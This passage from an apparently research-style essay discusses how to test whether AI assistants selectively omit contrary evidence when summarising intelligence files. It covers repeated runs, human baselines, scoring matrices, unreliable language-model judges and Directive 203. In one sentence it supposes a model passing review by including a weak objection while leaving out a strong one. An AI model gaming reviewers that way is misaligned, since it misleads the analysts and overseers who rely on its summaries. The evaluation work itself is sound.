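Running the same file again adds less information than testing a new one. Using k runs per item, with a correlation of r between runs, multiplies the number of items needed by (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Five runs would reduce 356 items to about 300 if r is 0.8, and to about 130 if r is 0.2. Treating repeated runs as separate evidence can create a false finding. When Fox and colleagues pooled three runs, two of their methods seemed to flag flawed notes more often than clean ones, by 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. When they took a majority verdict for each note, the differences fell to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Pairs from the same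 case file also share that file's peculiarities, so the analysis should treat the file as the unit.

### Comparisons with people, plain summaries and rereadings

People should summarise the same files to the same length for comparison, because an assistant with a selective loss of 5 points may still be better than an analyst with a loss of 15. But their summaries can't serve as the answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

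Other people should then read the summaries and judge the hypotheses, since readers can notice a slant that an omission rate doesn't measure. Cho and colleagues had three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases. They rated all of o1's defence-attorney summaries as favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The two sets differed by only a few points in the facts they included, so most of the slant probably came from framing.

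Some readers will disagree even about the same text. The experimenter can measure this noise with a second reading of the full file, as Lee and colleagues did in their study of decision flips. A model can read the file again, but a person would remember the first answer, so a test with human readers needs two separate groups.

To test whether a matrix helps, the experimenter has to give the assistant without one the same length limit and budget. Man and colleagues found that quadrupling the permitted length raised the share of cases in which the three best models kept everything by 33 percentage points on average. A longer matrix could therefore appear to reduce selective loss when it had only reduced general loss. A matrix may also need dozens of model calls, and with the same budget a plain assistant could write several summaries and merge them.

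### Scoring a matrix

A judge of general quality might reward the wrong features. In the hypothesis-generation tests by Zhong and colleagues, the judging model's instructions include the rule "Selectivity is expertise". This rule is sensible for a short list of hypotheses to investigate, but it could lead the judge to mark down a matrix for including an unlikely rival hypothesis.

The cells give a better measure. Suppose a matrix rates the blood as 3 to 1 against an exercise and the trains as 15 to 1 in favour. These ratings are worth 4.8 and 11.8 decibans, when both should be 13. The matrix has therefore lost 8.2 decibans of contrary evidence and only 1.2 of supporting evidence, even though both reports have a row. A report without a row scores zero. If the matrix uses only plus and minus signs, the experimenter can check the direction of each cell but not its weight.

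Correct cells are of little use if the model ignored them when writing its conclusion. The experimenter can test whether it did by changing one item in the file. In the original ten-report file, removing the blood should raise the probability of an exercise from about 20% to 84%, while changing the name of the driver who delivered it should make no difference. The score is the share of files in which the conclusion changes when it should and not otherwise. Zhang and Li prove that a single run on the original data can't show whether an answer depends on the evidence, because two agents could produce identical runs and still respond differently to changed data.

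### Whether the scorers can be trusted

A full test produces thousands of outputs, so researchers would probably use a language model to score them. Fox and colleagues show that model judges can be very poor at detecting missing facts. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error, and tested eight versions of a model judge. The judges ranked the clean note higher in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, compared with 50% for guessing.

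The judge detected omissions better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of the two methods for doing this flagged only 37% of notes with omissions, along with 6% of clean ones.

Planting the evidence makes scoring easier, because the experimenter already knows which fact to look for. The judge only has to decide whether the summary says that field hospitals received blood. Man and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 93% of 300 such decisions. If a judge was wrong 7% of the time in each direction, true omission rates of 40% and 30% would appear as 41.4% and 32.8%, and the test would need almost 500 items in each group instead of 356.

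Testing more items would not fix judging errors that favour one side. A judge might accept a loose paraphrase of the train order because the rest of the summary also points to an exercise, but reject an equally loose paraphrase of the blood delivery. That would look like selective loss by the assistant. The judge should therefore see only the planted fact and the summary, with no mention of either hypothesis, and people should check its decisions on both kinds of item.

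A judge also needs the right answer for each version of the file. Zhang and Li's judges had only the original answer, and when the data supported a different answer, they gave agents that followed the data higher scores only 10–12% of the time. Asking the judges to grade whether answers followed the data raised that share above 70%.

Karkehabadi and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a judge. It edits the source and measures how the summary's probability changes. On 80 matched pairs, it had a 76–83% chance of rating a summary that omitted a fact as more suspect than one that included it. This fell to 59–62% after the researchers adjusted for wording changes that didn't affect meaning, so the method can't yet replace a direct check.

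Measures of how a summary handles conflict can't replace a test for selective loss either. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) counts the claims in an answer that some documents support and others contradict. A summary of the border file that reported only the televised rehearsals would score perfectly, because no document contradicts the claim that they took place.

### Whether planted items resemble real anomalies

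Matching removes some of the reasons an assistant may lose real contrary evidence. The report of the blood, for example, is easy to lose partly because it is short, indirect and unlike anything else in the file. An assistant could therefore treat matched items evenly and still lose most of the contrary evidence in a real case.

A second test could match items on diagnosticity alone and let them differ in length, position and directness, as they do in real files. If selective loss were 25 points in this test and 5 in the fully matched one, about 20 points would come from the length, position and directness that contrary evidence tends to have. The experimenter could use closed cases but would have to disguise the names, because a model may already know how a famous case ended.

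True anomalies need their own comparison. For example, soldiers near the border might be putting up tents for thousands of civilians, which could be equally unlikely in an exercise and an attack. The experimenter can then compare how often the assistant omits this with how often it omits a routine item that also has a likelihood ratio of 1, such as a weather report. Planted sentences may stand out because of their style, which would make the assistant look better than it is. If people can pick them out of the file, the experimenter should rewrite them.

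### Directive 203 as a yardstick

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI directive on analytic standards, requires analysts to acknowledge contrary information and assess plausible alternatives. Each agency must also review its own products against the standards. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023.

The directive sets no acceptable omission rate and doesn't require reviewers to compare a product with the file it was based on, so they could easily miss an omission. A model could also satisfy a reviewer by including a weak objection and leaving out a strong one. Van Gelder (2019) questioned whether ODNI's rating scale for these reviews is reliable or valid, and noted that the document describing it did not seem to be public.

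John Borek and Seth Marcotte nevertheless used the scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts, in a study supported by ODNI. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. They scored highest on communication, including the analysis of alternatives and clear argument. Those categories cover the directive's requirements on rival hypotheses and contrary information, so a model can apparently score well on them without anyone measuring what it left out.

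In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how to verify that models meet the directive's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, and whether anyone can ensure that their summaries are trustworthy. The staff mentions invented sources and inconsistent outputs but not omissions. A matched-pair test would answer part of the question, because the directive defines objectivity to include considering contrary information.

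No public study appears to have run the whole test. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes showing where sources disagree. Man and colleagues planted the evidence, and Cho and colleagues calculated the right difference, but neither study matched items on diagnosticity or changed which hypothesis the file favoured. Most of the expense of the full test would be in writing several hundred matched reports and paying analysts to weigh them and summarise the same files, and computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.
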